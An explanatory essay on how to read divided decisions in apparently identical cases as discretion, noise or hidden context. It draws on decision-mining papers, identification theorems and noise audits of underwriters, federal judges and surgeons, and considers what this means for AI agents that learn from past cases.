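# When People Decided Like Cases Differently: Discretion, Noise or Hidden Context, and What an AI Agent Should Do

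## What does it mean that people chose differently in the same situation?

Organisations that decide many similar cases, such as courts, hospitals, insurers and customer-service desks, usually keep records of their decisions. These records often show people choosing differently in cases that look the same. Anyone who wants to learn from past decisions has to work out what these differences mean. That now includes the developers of AI systems that take over such work.

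A hypothetical support desk gives customers 30 days to request a refund. In one year, it receives 100 requests that are each two days late. Apart from names and order numbers, the requests are identical in every recorded field: the product, the price, the delay, the customer's history and the reason ticked on the form. Staff grant 60 and refuse 40.

Someone who reads the file later could explain the split in three ways. Staff may have been free to use their judgment when a request was a few days late, so a refund and a refusal were both acceptable. Perhaps staff were simply inconsistent, and a customer's chances depended on who handled the request or how that person's morning had gone. Or perhaps some customers gave information that nobody recorded. For example, a woman explains on the phone that she spent the last week of the month in hospital, and the clerk believes her and grants the refund,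 but the form has nowhere to record her reason.

These readings are usually called discretion, noise and hidden context. Discretion is the freedom a rule or role gives someone to choose among acceptable actions. Lawyers sometimes use the word more loosely, for any freedom an official has in practice because nothing effectively stops them, but getting away with handing out refunds does not give a clerk permission to do it. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Hidden context means facts that influenced the choice but are missing from the record.

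### Identical in the record

No two refund requests are strictly identical, because different people send them on different days for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) separates identity, which a thing has only with itself, from equality, which holds between different things that match in at least one respect and differ in others. So anyone who calls two things equal has to specify in what respect. At the refund desk, two requests count as equal when they match in the fields on the form. Whoever designed the form may have done so for the accounts department, and left out details that department didn't need.

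Calling two requests identical means only that they match on the parts of the record someone chose to compare, and that choice takes some judgment. If the order number counts, no two requests match, and the division disappears only because there is nothing left to compare. Leaving out the price makes a late request for a cable and a late request for a laptop the same situation.

Adding a field can therefore split one situation into two. Suppose the desk uses its call recordings to add a column for what each customer said on the phone. If all 60 successful customers gave a serious reason for the delay, and none of the other 40 did, then the file contained two situations, each with one answer. They looked like one situation because the form didn't record what customers said.

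In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) plot two groups of points that overlap along a single axis, so nobody can tell which group a new point in the overlap belongs to. Adding a second axis separates the groups and removes the uncertainty. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness that more data of the same kind will not remove, and epistemic when it comes from ignorance that more information can remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither label is absolute, because uncertainty that is aleatoric under one description of the cases can be epistemic under another.

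A description with more fields takes more data to learn from, according to the same paper. Five new yes-or-no columns would sort the 100 late requests into as many as 32 groups of about three requests each. If a group has two refunds and one refusal, the desk can tell very little about whether its practice is divided on that kind of request.

Complaints about fairness also depend on how the cases are described. The principle that like cases should be treated alike goes back to Aristotle, and few people dispute it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is empty until someone specifies which features make cases alike. A customer among the 40 who complains that others in the same position got their money is assuming that the form records everything relevant about that position. This may well be right, but it still has to be argued for.

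### The parts of a decision

Some of the terms used here come from decision mining, a branch of computer science that tries to recover the rules behind an organisation's choices from its logs. *Decision Mining Revisited* (Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues, 2016) uses "decision point" for a place in a process where several activities could come next and exactly one of them does. In one of its examples, after the police create a traffic fine, the offender pays it, the police send a notice, or the case closes. When the status field reads "unpaid", payment and a notice are both still possible, and nothing in the log determines which will follow. The paper suggests that this may depend on circumstances outside the log, since offenders can pay some fines on the spot. Older methods assumed that the rules at a decision point never overlap and that the log holds every factor that matters. The paper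 drops both assumptions, arguing that rules conflict and that workers respond to things the system does not store.

According to Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Decision Mining in Business Processes*, each log entry refers to a case and an activity, and in most systems also to a time, a performer and some further data. They turn a decision point into a table with one row for each past case. The last column holds the choice, and the other columns hold data that existed before it. In their example, an insurer's staff decide whether to give a claim a full or a quick check, and the columns for earlier data give the amount, the customer and the type of policy. The table leaves out later data because a field that someone filled in after the decision cannot have influenced it.

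| Letter | Name | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| X | recorded features | product, price, days late, customer history, reason ticked |
| A | choice | grant or refuse |
| J | decider | the member of staff who handled the request |
| U | hidden context | the hospital stay that the customer mentioned on the phone |
| Y | outcome | what happened later, such as whether the customer bought again or disputed the charge |

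Two cases are apparently identical when they have the same X. Practice is divided at a given X when the past choices A include more than one action.

The log often contains J, but J stays separate from X because it describes the person who decided, not the request. Y, the outcome, is also separate from A, the choice. Writers on AI systems that reuse old cases often call the recorded decision itself the "outcome", but here a refund is a choice and the customer coming back the following month is an outcome.

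Taken literally, U ("facts that influenced the choice but are missing from the record") would include the clerk's headache. It is more useful to limit U to facts about the case and to count facts about the decider or the moment as noise. Adding a "reason for decision" box to the record does not reliably turn U into X. *Agentic Context Management* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, asserts that most decisions in organisations are implicit and go unrecorded, and that the rationales people do write down are often justifications after the fact.

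### Mixtures, and the question of permission

The decisions in a single file can have more than one explanation. Suppose that 25 of the 100 late customers gave a reason on the phone that any member of staff would accept, and all 25 got their refund. Three people handled the other 75 requests, which came with no reason. Ines granted all 30 of hers because she thinks nobody should lose their money over two days. Tom also had 30, and he refused them all because he thinks deadlines should be enforced. Ravi granted 5 of his 15, roughly according to how tired he was. In total, 60 customers got refunds and 40 were refused.

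In the notation, the rate that the file shows is an average over everything that the comparison leaves out:

P(A = grant | X) = Σ P(A = grant | X, U, J) × P(U, J | X)

The sum runs over the combinations of hidden context and decider. With the numbers above, it is 0.25 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × ⅓ = 0.60. Many other sets of numbers also give 0.60. For example, every clerk might be lenient to exactly the customers with a good excuse, or every clerk might toss a slightly weighted coin. How far anyone can infer the components of the total from the records alone is a separate question.

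*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists possible reasons for a judge's decision that the court data cannot explain: evidence missing from the database, incorrect data, the judge's personal bias, corruption, or randomness. Incorrect data fits fairly well under hidden context. If a clerk typed "two days late" for a request that came in on time, the true date influenced the decision but is missing from the record.

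Bias is more troublesome. Suppose Tom refuses callers with a foreign accent and makes exceptions for the rest. The accent belongs to U by definition, because it is a fact about the customer that influenced the choice and no field records it. But the accent doesn't justify his decision, so finding the hidden fact can explain a choice and also show that it was wrong.

The three readings answer different questions. Hidden context is a claim about causes, that something about the case but missing from the file influenced the decider. Noise is also mainly a claim about causes, that the variation came from the decider or the occasion, not the case. Discretion means that the rules or the role left the choice open, and it doesn't explain why a particular clerk chose one way. We could therefore know what caused all 100 decisions and still not know whether the manual allowed them.

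Ines would grant the same request on any day, but this consistent behaviour can be called either noise or discretion. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, McKinsey Quarterly's 2021 interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". He insists on the word "unwanted" because people sometimes do want judgments to vary. He counts two things as noise. Level noise is a steady difference between people, such as one rater being more generous than another on average. Occasion noise is a difference within one person, who is in a better mood on some days than on others. Variation caused by Ravi's tiredness is occasion noise. Ines's generosity and Tom's strictness are level noise if the desk wants its staff to be interchangeable, and discretion if it meant each of them to use their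 own judgment.

So whether a difference counts as noise depends on more than its cause. *Noise*, the 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defines system noise in a passage that Econlib quotes as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical". The log can't show whether two clerks should have agreed, so someone with authority over the desk has to decide that.

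Being allowed to reach either answer also doesn't mean being allowed to reach it in any way. A manual that lets Ravi grant or refuse probably doesn't let him decide based on how well he slept, so a refusal can be both within his discretion and noisy. Counting past choices cannot establish when this kind of discretion is legitimate or what a decision-maker owes the people affected, because those are questions about standards.

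What we can tell a single customer also depends on which reading is right. A call recording can show that a refund followed a story about a hospital, and the manual can show that a refusal was allowed. But in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman explains that nobody can identify noise in one judgment, because it is a statistical property of many. The desk might learn that its decisions on late refunds are noisy and still be unable to tell any one of the 40 customers that noise was the reason for their decision.

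### Why the reading matters to an AI agent

An AI agent, a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, can draw on the refund file in two main ways. Its developers may train it on the file so that it chooses as staff did, which is called imitation learning. Or its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, may tell it to follow past practice and let it look up old cases as it works. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the second way in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. A refund desk has a written policy, a stream of requests and a store of earlier decisions, and software places similar past cases next to the policy for a language model to read. They point out that the decision stored with an old case can be wrong. Their requests are also close calls. In one, the hot water in a holiday flat runs out after ten minutes, and the policy covers amenities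 that do not function but excludes minor inconveniences, so two careful people with all the facts could still disagree.

Suppose a 101st request arrives, two days late like the others. If the split was noise, the agent should give little weight to the old proportions. Refunding 60% of such customers at random would still leave the outcome to chance, and refunding all of them because most got refunds would enforce a rule that nobody adopted. The agent would do better to find out what the desk wants and apply that to everyone.

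If the staff decided differently because of hidden context, treating the cases alike is a mistake. The agent lacks a fact that the staff had, so it should ask the customer whether anything prevented an earlier request.

If the desk gave its staff discretion, either answer may be acceptable, and there need not be a missing fact that explains the difference. It is still unclear whether the agent has that discretion too. The desk trusted Ines and Tom, whom it had hired and could talk to, and it may not have meant to trust software in the same way. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) raises this worry about annotators, the people or programs that judge which of two AI answers is better and whose judgments then train a model. Annotators may use their discretion arbitrarily, and the model may fail to reproduce how they used it. The paper also notes that a judge's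 ruling enters the law slowly and other courts can correct it, while a deployed model can repeat one discretionary choice across millions of conversations. Tom's strictness affected the customers who happened to reach him, but an agent that learned from him and answered every request would apply it to all the firm's customers who asked for refunds.

Each misreading causes a different harm. A developer who mistakes hidden context for noise will replace the varied decisions with a single rule, and if that rule is to refuse, the woman from the hospital loses her refund. A developer who mistakes noise for hidden context will build an agent that keeps questioning customers or passing requests to a colleague, looking for a reason that never existed. And if the manager wanted staff to be free to be lenient about two days, an agent that treats their leniency as an error will remove that freedom without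 anyone having decided to.

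## Can the records alone show why people chose differently?

A file that holds only the recorded features and the choices cannot show why people chose differently in apparently identical cases. Refund desks that work in different ways can produce the same 60 refunds and 40 refusals, and more records of the same kind would not distinguish them.

### Three desks, one file

Imagine three versions of the desk, each with 100 requests that came two days late. At the first, every clerk grants each request at random with probability 0.6. At the second, lenient clerks grant everything, strict clerks refuse everything, and the lenient ones happen to handle 60 of the requests. At the third, all clerks follow the same unwritten rule to refund anyone who was ill. Sixty customers mention an illness on the phone, but the form has no field for it.

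| Desk | What lies behind the split | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | luck alone | 0.6 |
| Clerks | 60% of requests reach a lenient clerk | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Illness | 60% of customers mention an illness | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

If each request has an independent 60% chance of coming from an ill customer, or of reaching a lenient clerk, then any particular sequence of 60 refunds and 40 refusals has the same probability, 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, at all three desks. The chance desk would grant exactly 60 refunds in only about 8% of years, but so would the other two, because the number of ill customers and the number of requests that reach a lenient clerk also vary from year to year. Someone who began by thinking the three desks equally likely should still think so after reading the file. A million requests would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but wouldn't change those odds.

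The desks would still react differently to changes. If the manager replaced the strict clerks with lenient ones, every customer at the second desk would get a refund, but nothing would change at the third. A flu epidemic would raise the refund rate only at the third. Software that granted 60% of requests at random would behave like the first desk. At the third, it would on average refuse 24 of the 60 customers who had been ill and refund 24 of the 40 who had not.

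### Some hidden reason always fits

A fixed rule could also produce the chance desk's records. Suppose each request has a hidden number U, drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1, and clerks grant the request if U is below 0.6. Anyone who knew U could predict every decision, but the records would look the same as if the clerks had decided at random. If the desk grants only 20% of requests that are ten days late, the cutoff for those is 0.2. If clerks can also offer a voucher, the range is split into three parts, one for each possible decision.

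The same result holds far beyond refunds. *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review of methods for producing data from a learned distribution, states the general version, called the noise outsourcing theorem. Under a mild technical condition, any choice A that varies at random for a given X equals G(X, U), where G is a fixed function and U is a uniform random number independent of X. The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, so it gives no reason to think that anything at the desk corresponds to U.

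The hidden variable can also look much more like a fact about a customer. *Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (2026) rewrites it as a list with one entry for each possible X. A customer's list might read "two days late: grant; ten days late: refuse", and the actual delay determines which entry applies. Anyone could construct such lists from the refund rates alone, so a list need not measure how good the customer's excuse was.

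Physicists have argued about a similar move for decades, because some of them hoped that hidden variables would remove the randomness from quantum mechanics. In *A Classification of Hidden-Variable Properties*, Brandenburger and Yanofsky (2007) reduce the dispute to probability theory and prove that any table of probabilities has an equivalent model in which a hidden variable fixes every result. In one of their proofs, the hidden variable contains all the information there is, including the result. At the refund desk, the hidden fact about a customer would then be that she gets a refund. Brandenburger and Yanofsky concede that this is physically unsatisfying, and they quote the physicist John Bell, who wrote in 1971 that unrestricted hidden variables can trivially account for any results. A model with no working hidden variable, in which everything is due to chance, also fits.

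Bell's theorem places restrictions on the hidden variable, so a hidden-variable explanation can turn out to be wrong. Roughly, the variable must not depend on which measurements the experimenters choose, and once its value is given, the result for one particle must not depend on what happens to another. No hidden variable can meet those conditions and also reproduce certain probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts.

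Likewise, the claim that there was a hidden reason is informative about the refund desk only if it leads to further predictions. If the reason was that the customers had been ill, the call recordings should mention illness, some customers should be able to produce a doctor's letter, and a second clerk who hears the same call should reach the same decision. The claim that U was below 0.6 leads to no such predictions.

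The economics paper *Revealed Information* (2024) shows what further information would limit such claims. It uses a decider's preferences, prior beliefs and observed mix of actions to determine whether the decider, such as a judge setting bail, could have been responding sensibly to some information. Suppose the clerks at the refund desk want to grant a request only when the customer is at least 50% likely to have been ill. If their beliefs are accurate, at least 30 of the 60 customers with refunds must have been ill. Private knowledge could explain the refunds if a survey found that 40 of all 100 customers had been ill, but not if it found only 20. Without such a figure, we would have no way to test the claim that the clerks knew something.

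Rambachan (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* about judges, doctors and managers whose decisions rest on a prediction. Without further assumptions, a researcher can explain any pattern in their choices by preferences that vary with the recorded features or by sufficiently good private information. So when a judge's decisions look erratic, the data alone can't show whether the judge made mistakes or learned something in the courtroom that went unrecorded.

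### What decision mining can recover

Decision mining tries to find the rules behind logged choices. It usually uses a decision tree, which sorts past cases by a series of questions about their recorded features until each group contains mostly one choice. Rozinat and van der Aalst turn each path through the tree into a rule. In their insurance example, staff do a full check if the policy is of the normal type and the claim exceeds 500, and a simpler check otherwise. The method works well here because the claim amount and policy type determine the choice in every case.

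A rule can predict choices perfectly and still miss the reason for them. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2021), in *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results*, simulated a factory that accepts a workpiece if three measurements lie within the tolerances on its drawing. They gave 2,000 workpieces to an ordinary decision tree, holding back a tenth for testing, and its rule was 100% accurate. But the rule compared the measurements with fixed numbers instead of the tolerances, so it contained none of the six true conditions. A tree that could compare columns with each other found all six. On a real log of loan applications, one tool proposed that a loan goes ahead when the credit score is not equal to the monthly cost. That rule was right 70% of the time, but it is very unlikely that anyone at the bank used it to make decisions.

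An ordinary decision tree also has a problem where people handle similar cases differently, because it assigns one action to each group of cases and counts any other action as an error. Mannhardt and colleagues designed their algorithm to learn from those errors. In their traffic-fine example, the first tree splits the fines by status, predicting that the case closes if the status is "paid" and that a notice follows if it is "unpaid". But the next event was a payment in 10 of the 30 cases where the tree predicts a notice, so the tree, taken literally, wrongly rules out payment at this stage.

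The algorithm then grows a second tree from those ten cases alone. All ten are payments, so the tree has nothing to split and always predicts payment. The last step adds the condition that led to the errors, "unpaid", to the rule for payment, so two rules now overlap.

| Next event | Condition from the first tree | Condition after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Case closes | paid | paid |
| Police send a notice | unpaid | unpaid |
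| Offender pays | none | unpaid |

Two safeguards keep the algorithm from turning every stray error into a rule. The number of misclassified cases must exceed a minimum that the user sets, and the new action must account for a large enough share of them (more than half in the experiments). If the second tree splits the errors, the algorithm joins the old condition to each new one, so the rules overlap for only some cases.

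The paper measures the effects of this with fitness and precision. Fitness is the share of logged choices that the rules permit. In the group of unpaid fines, it rises from 20 of 30 to all 30. Precision compares the actions people took in a situation with those the rules would allow. Rules that allow every action have perfect fitness but are nearly uninformative, while limiting them to exactly one action makes them precise but often wrong. Mannhardt and colleagues accept some loss of precision to get better fitness.

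They tested the method on more than 150,000 Italian traffic fines and on the records of 1,056 hospital patients with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening condition that usually follows an infection. The hospital could admit a patient to normal care, to intensive care, or not at all. An ordinary decision tree predicted normal care for every patient whose blood lactate had been measured and no admission for everyone else, so it never predicted intensive care. The overlapping rules also allowed normal care for any patient with a lactate measurement, but they added a second possible outcome, which was intensive care if the patient had low blood pressure and no admission otherwise.

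This describes the hospital's practice better, but it does not explain why two patients with the same readings went to different wards. Mannhardt and colleagues think that factors missing from the log probably decided it. They may well be right, since doctors can see their patients, but the algorithm's output doesn't support that guess, because it would show the same overlap if the doctors had chosen at random.

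At the refund desk, for example, the requests are identical, so the first tree has nothing to split on and predicts a refund for everyone. The 40 refusals become its errors, and the second tree predicts a refusal for all of them. The merged rules then allow clerks to grant or refuse any request that is two days late. The paper acknowledges that with only two options, the method can end up with a rule that is always true. In this example, the method gives the same result for the chance desk, the clerk desk and the illness desk.

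### Two proofs that more data of some kinds are not enough

Adding outcomes to the file looks promising because, if staff respond to needs that the file omits, the people they help should do better afterwards. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such data could prove that college advisors use knowledge an algorithm lacks. In the paper, an action is "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of something missing from the data, and it helps students with that hidden feature more than it would help others.

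They prove that features, actions and outcomes cannot establish this by constructing two worlds that produce the same data, only one of which contains expert targeting. The proof uses only probabilities, but an example with 800 students illustrates it. In the first world, 400 students have a health problem that the file omits. The advisor offers a special timetable to all of them and, at random, to 200 of the others. The timetable works for every student with the health problem and for half of the rest, and nobody does well without it. In the second world, no hidden health problem is involved. The advisor offers the timetable to 600 students at random, and it works for five in six of them.

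| What the file contains | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| No offer, student does badly | 200 | 200 |
| Offer, student does badly | 100 | 600 × 1/6 = 100 |
| Offer, student does well | 400 + 100 = 500 | 600 × 5/6 = 500 |

For simplicity, the proof leaves out the recorded features, but Schechtman and colleagues note that the example can be extended to include them. A larger university would only produce the same table with bigger numbers.

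Outcomes can still rule out expert targeting if students with the same recorded features do equally well with or without the offer, unless two effects happen to cancel exactly. But a link between offers and success, which exists in both worlds here, may mean only that the timetable works. The university could tell the two worlds apart by offering the timetable to students at random. It would still work for 83% of them in the second world but for only 75% in the first, where random offers would not use what the advisor knew. Schechtman and colleagues conclude that researchers also need qualitative evidence of how advisors make their choices.

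Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a limit on inferring what a person wants that remains even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and tries to infer R and p from it. The first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is that one possible planner produces π whatever the person wants.

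Tom, the clerk who refuses every late request that comes without a reason, is a simple case. He may want to refuse these requests and do so competently, he may want to grant them but always do the opposite of what he wants, or he may want nothing and refuse mechanically. These explanations correspond to three pairs in the paper, and they will always predict the same refusals.

Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper argues that choosing the simplest account does not solve this problem. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so the perverse Tom is about as simple as the sensible one. Their three extreme accounts are also among the simplest, because a program can derive each of them directly from the behaviour. A realistic account, with ordinary goals and a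 particular set of human biases, probably needs a longer program. They argue for this last claim but do not prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Tom's colleagues would dismiss the idea that he wants to give refunds and fails every time. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them will be enough for a machine to infer the rest. Tom's colleagues are surely right about him, but their confidence comes from knowing people, and they could not have got it from refund records alone, however many there were.

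The same difficulty arises when we ask whether people decided like cases differently because of discretion or noise, since that also depends on what they wanted. Asking Tom is sensible, but his answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if we assume that he knows his own reasons and reports them honestly.

### Data that can separate the desks

Each of these results is about one kind of data. Other kinds can be used to tell the three desks apart, but this always requires an assumption.

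The log often includes the clerks' names. At the clerk desk, some clerks grant everything and others nothing, while at the other two desks everyone grants about 60%. But if the illness desk's phone system sent all medical calls to one team, that team would grant all its requests and look lenient, although its members apply the same rule as everyone else. Assigning requests to clerks at random removes this problem. Some courts come close to this, and Rambachan's analysis relies on the nearly random assignment of New York City judges to defendants. Even random assignment does not distinguish the chance desk from the illness desk, because the clerks' refund rates look alike at both.

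Showing the same full case twice, including the phone call, does distinguish the desks. At the chance desk, two decisions on one case agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, whoever makes them. At the illness desk, they always agree. At the clerk desk, a clerk who sees the case again always repeats the first decision, but two clerks drawn at random from a large staff agree only 52% of the time. Organisations use this design in noise audits, giving several of their professionals the same cases to judge.

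At a real desk, decisions probably differ for a mixture of reasons. At the desk of Ines, Tom and Ravi, 25 of the 100 customers had a reason that everyone accepts. If we treat Ravi's choices as random, we would expect about 93% of the decisions to stay the same if each clerk decided their own cases again. If two different clerks decided each case, they would agree only half the time. Most of that disagreement comes from steady differences between the clerks, and little of it from Ravi's tiredness.

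Outcomes can reveal that people knew something missing from the records, if that fact also affects what happens later. But nobody observes what would have followed from the other choice, so Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, had to develop special methods to test whether judges who overrule a bail algorithm have information that it lacks. Stated reasons are the most direct evidence, but they depend on people writing down what moved them. Even the advisors in the study by Schechtman and colleagues, who kept detailed logs, sometimes failed to tick the box for a step that their own comments described.

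| Extra data | Chance desk | Clerk desk | Illness desk | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | every clerk grants about 60% | some grant all, others none | every clerk grants about 60% | clerks received similar mixes of cases |
| Same full case shown twice | 52% agreement, with one clerk or two | one clerk always agrees with themselves; two agree about 52% of the time | full agreement | the copy contains all that the first clerk knew, and nobody remembers the case |
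| Random assignment of cases | no real gap between clerks | the gap between clerks remains | no real gap between clerks | assignment really is random, and each clerk has enough cases |
| Outcomes | differ only through the effect of the refund | differ only through the effect of the refund | may also differ because of the illness | illness affects the outcome, and analysts can separate its effect from that of the refund |
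| Stated reasons | no fact about the customer separates refunds from refusals | reasons follow the clerk's general attitude | refunds mention illness and refusals do not | clerks know their reasons and record them honestly, for refusals as well as refunds |

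## How much do professionals' judgments vary when the case is the same?

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend a noise audit, in which several professionals read the same written cases and decide alone, so nobody can be responding to information that the others lack, such as a phone call.

Firms sometimes get a consistency check by accident. In *Noise*, an article that preceded the book of the same name, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues describe a customer who mistakenly sent the same application to two offices of a financial services firm. Both offices had the same guidelines, but they returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor.

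### The parts of an error

Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, set out the book's two main equations for readers in radiation oncology:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the errors around that average. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is six years. If two judges both give eight, the mean squared error is 4, all of it bias. If one gives four and the other eight, the average sentence is right, but each defendant's sentence is still wrong by two years, so the mean squared error is again 4, all of it noise.

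An audit compares the judges only with each other, so it can measure noise even when no one knows the right answer, but it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

System noise is the total variation between judges who decide the same cases. In this small audit, two judges sentence two offenders:

| | Case A | Case B | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4 years | 8 years | 6 |
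| Judge 2 | 8 years | 8 years | 8 |
| Average for the case | 6 | 8 | 7 |

In case A, each sentence is two years from the case average, so the variance is 4. In case B, the variance is 0. System noise squared is the average of the two variances, which is 2.

Level noise depends only on the judges' averages. Each is one year from the overall average of 7, which gives a variance of 1. If that were the only difference between the judges, Judge 1 would always be one year below the case average and Judge 2 one year above it. They would give 5 and 7 years in case A, and 7 and 9 in case B. Each actual sentence differs from these figures by one year, so the remaining variance, which is pattern noise, is also 1. Level noise and pattern noise add up to the total noise variance of 2.

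Judge 1 may always go easy on offenders like the one in case A, or may have read that file on a good day. Pattern noise includes both possibilities:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

This holds if the two parts are unrelated. Separating them requires showing Judge 1 the same case again, which many audits don't do.

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses these terms differently. It counts everything stable in a person's judgments as bias, including level noise and stable pattern noise, and uses "noise" only for what changes from one judgment to the next.

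### Underwriters and federal judges

The best-known audit took place at an insurance company. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman's account, in which about 50 underwriters priced fraud insurance for financial firms. The company created the cases to resemble the underwriters' everyday work. To measure disagreement, the researchers took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two.

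According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), the median difference between quotes was 55%. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* illustrates this with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, whose $7,200 difference is about 55% of their $13,100 average. Claims adjusters at the same company differed by a median of 43%. When asked how much variation they expected in expert judgments, 828 executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10%.

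This result comes from one company, and we can't tell from a median difference between pairs whether some underwriters always charge more or whether each has their own view of particular risks. But the disagreement counts as noise by the standard of the business, because an insurer wants its underwriters to speak with "one voice", as Kahneman explains in The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*. One senior executive estimated that the inconsistency cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, through quotes that were too high to win business or too low to cover the risk.

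The sentencing study that the book discusses is much better documented. In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) surveyed 264 US federal judges in the autumn of 1979, and their main analysis covers 208 of them. Interviewers gave each judge, in chambers, 16 cards that each listed seven facts about an imaginary crime. One card described a bank robber aged 18 to 24 with no criminal record, who followed the lead of others and pleaded guilty. The robbery involved less than $1,000, but someone used a weapon and a victim was seriously injured. The judges could choose any combination of prison, supervision and a fine.

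The researchers then split the variation in the answers into the effect of the case, the effect of the judge's general severity, and interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

| Part of the sentence | Case | Judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
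| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The facts on the card explained less than half of the variation in prison terms. The judge's general severity, which is level noise, explained 21%. Pattern noise explained another 22.8% and came mostly from interactions between judges and particular features of a case. The largest interaction involved the type of crime, because some judges were relatively hard on bank robbery and others on fraud.

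Summaries for general readers express these shares in years. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* gives an average sentence of seven years and a difference of 3.5 years between two randomly chosen judges. The average matches the 84 months in the original paper. The difference is also plausible, because the paper's sums of squares give a standard deviation of roughly four years once the variation between cases is removed.

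In a smaller group of 116 judges, region, politics, and views on the aims of punishment and how well the courts achieved them together explained about 40% of the variation in average prison terms. Judges who cared more about keeping offenders off the streets gave longer sentences, as did judges in the South.

### What written cases leave out

A written case is designed to remove hidden context, but it also removes information that experts normally rely on. In court, a judge sees the defendant, hears the lawyers and reads a report on the offender's background. Clancy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the judges might have disagreed less if they had been given more than seven facts.

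The sentences could differ because the robbery card doesn't specify what the accomplice did. One judge may picture a frightened teenager waiting in the car, while another pictures someone holding the door shut. If so, they are in effect judging different cases, and a fuller file would bring their sentences closer together.

In response, the footnote cites earlier research in which people who made sentencing and parole decisions relied on no more than about five factors. Studies with fuller cases are a better reply. In 1974, the Federal Judicial Center published a study of judges in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes New York. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, these judges read presentence reports based largely on 20 real cases. Their sentences for the same case still commonly differed by several years, and in one case the harshest and mildest were more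 than 17 years apart.

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested its peer review in 2014 and 2021 by having two separate committees judge the same papers. The committee members read the full papers rather than summaries. Arbuzov reports that 49.5% of the papers accepted by one committee in 2014 were not accepted by the other, compared with 50.6% in 2021. The committees' average scores were fairly well correlated, at 0.55 to 0.59, but many papers were close to the cutoff, where small differences decide the result.

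Thin descriptions therefore can't be the whole explanation. They may still exaggerate the amount of disagreement, and survey answers have no consequences for a real offender. Clancy and colleagues compared their results with data on actual sentences. For bank robbery, four factors ranked in the same order in both: prior record, age, role in the crime, and whether the offender pleaded guilty. For fraud, age mattered less in the real data. This suggests that the judges responded to the cards much as they did in court, but not that they disagreed by the same amount. Clancy and colleagues advise readers to treat their figures as indicators, not precise measures of disparity in real sentences.

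### When the same expert sees the same case again

Measuring occasion noise requires a second judgment from the same person. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, searched for studies of this and other kinds of noise among doctors. Only 11 of 2,082 search results met their criteria, and they found three more studies in reference lists. None of the 14 discussed noise by that name.

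The most useful of them for this purpose is a survey of surgeons by Rutkow and colleagues. The surgeons considered 19 cases and later considered them again. In most of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed:

| Share of answers that changed | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| under 10% | 2 |
| 10–19% | 5 |
| 20–29% | 8 |
| 30–39% | 3 |
| over 40% | 1 |

Suppose a surgeon would recommend an operation 85% of the time when shown a certain case. Two of the surgeon's answers would differ with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about 26%. A surgeon can therefore lean fairly strongly toward one answer and still have a reversal rate typical of the survey.

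The surgeons also disagreed with each other. More than 90% gave the same answer in only five of the 19 test cases, while more than 95% did so in eight of nine control cases. So the variation was concentrated in cases that were hard to decide, and the surgeons weren't answering carelessly throughout.

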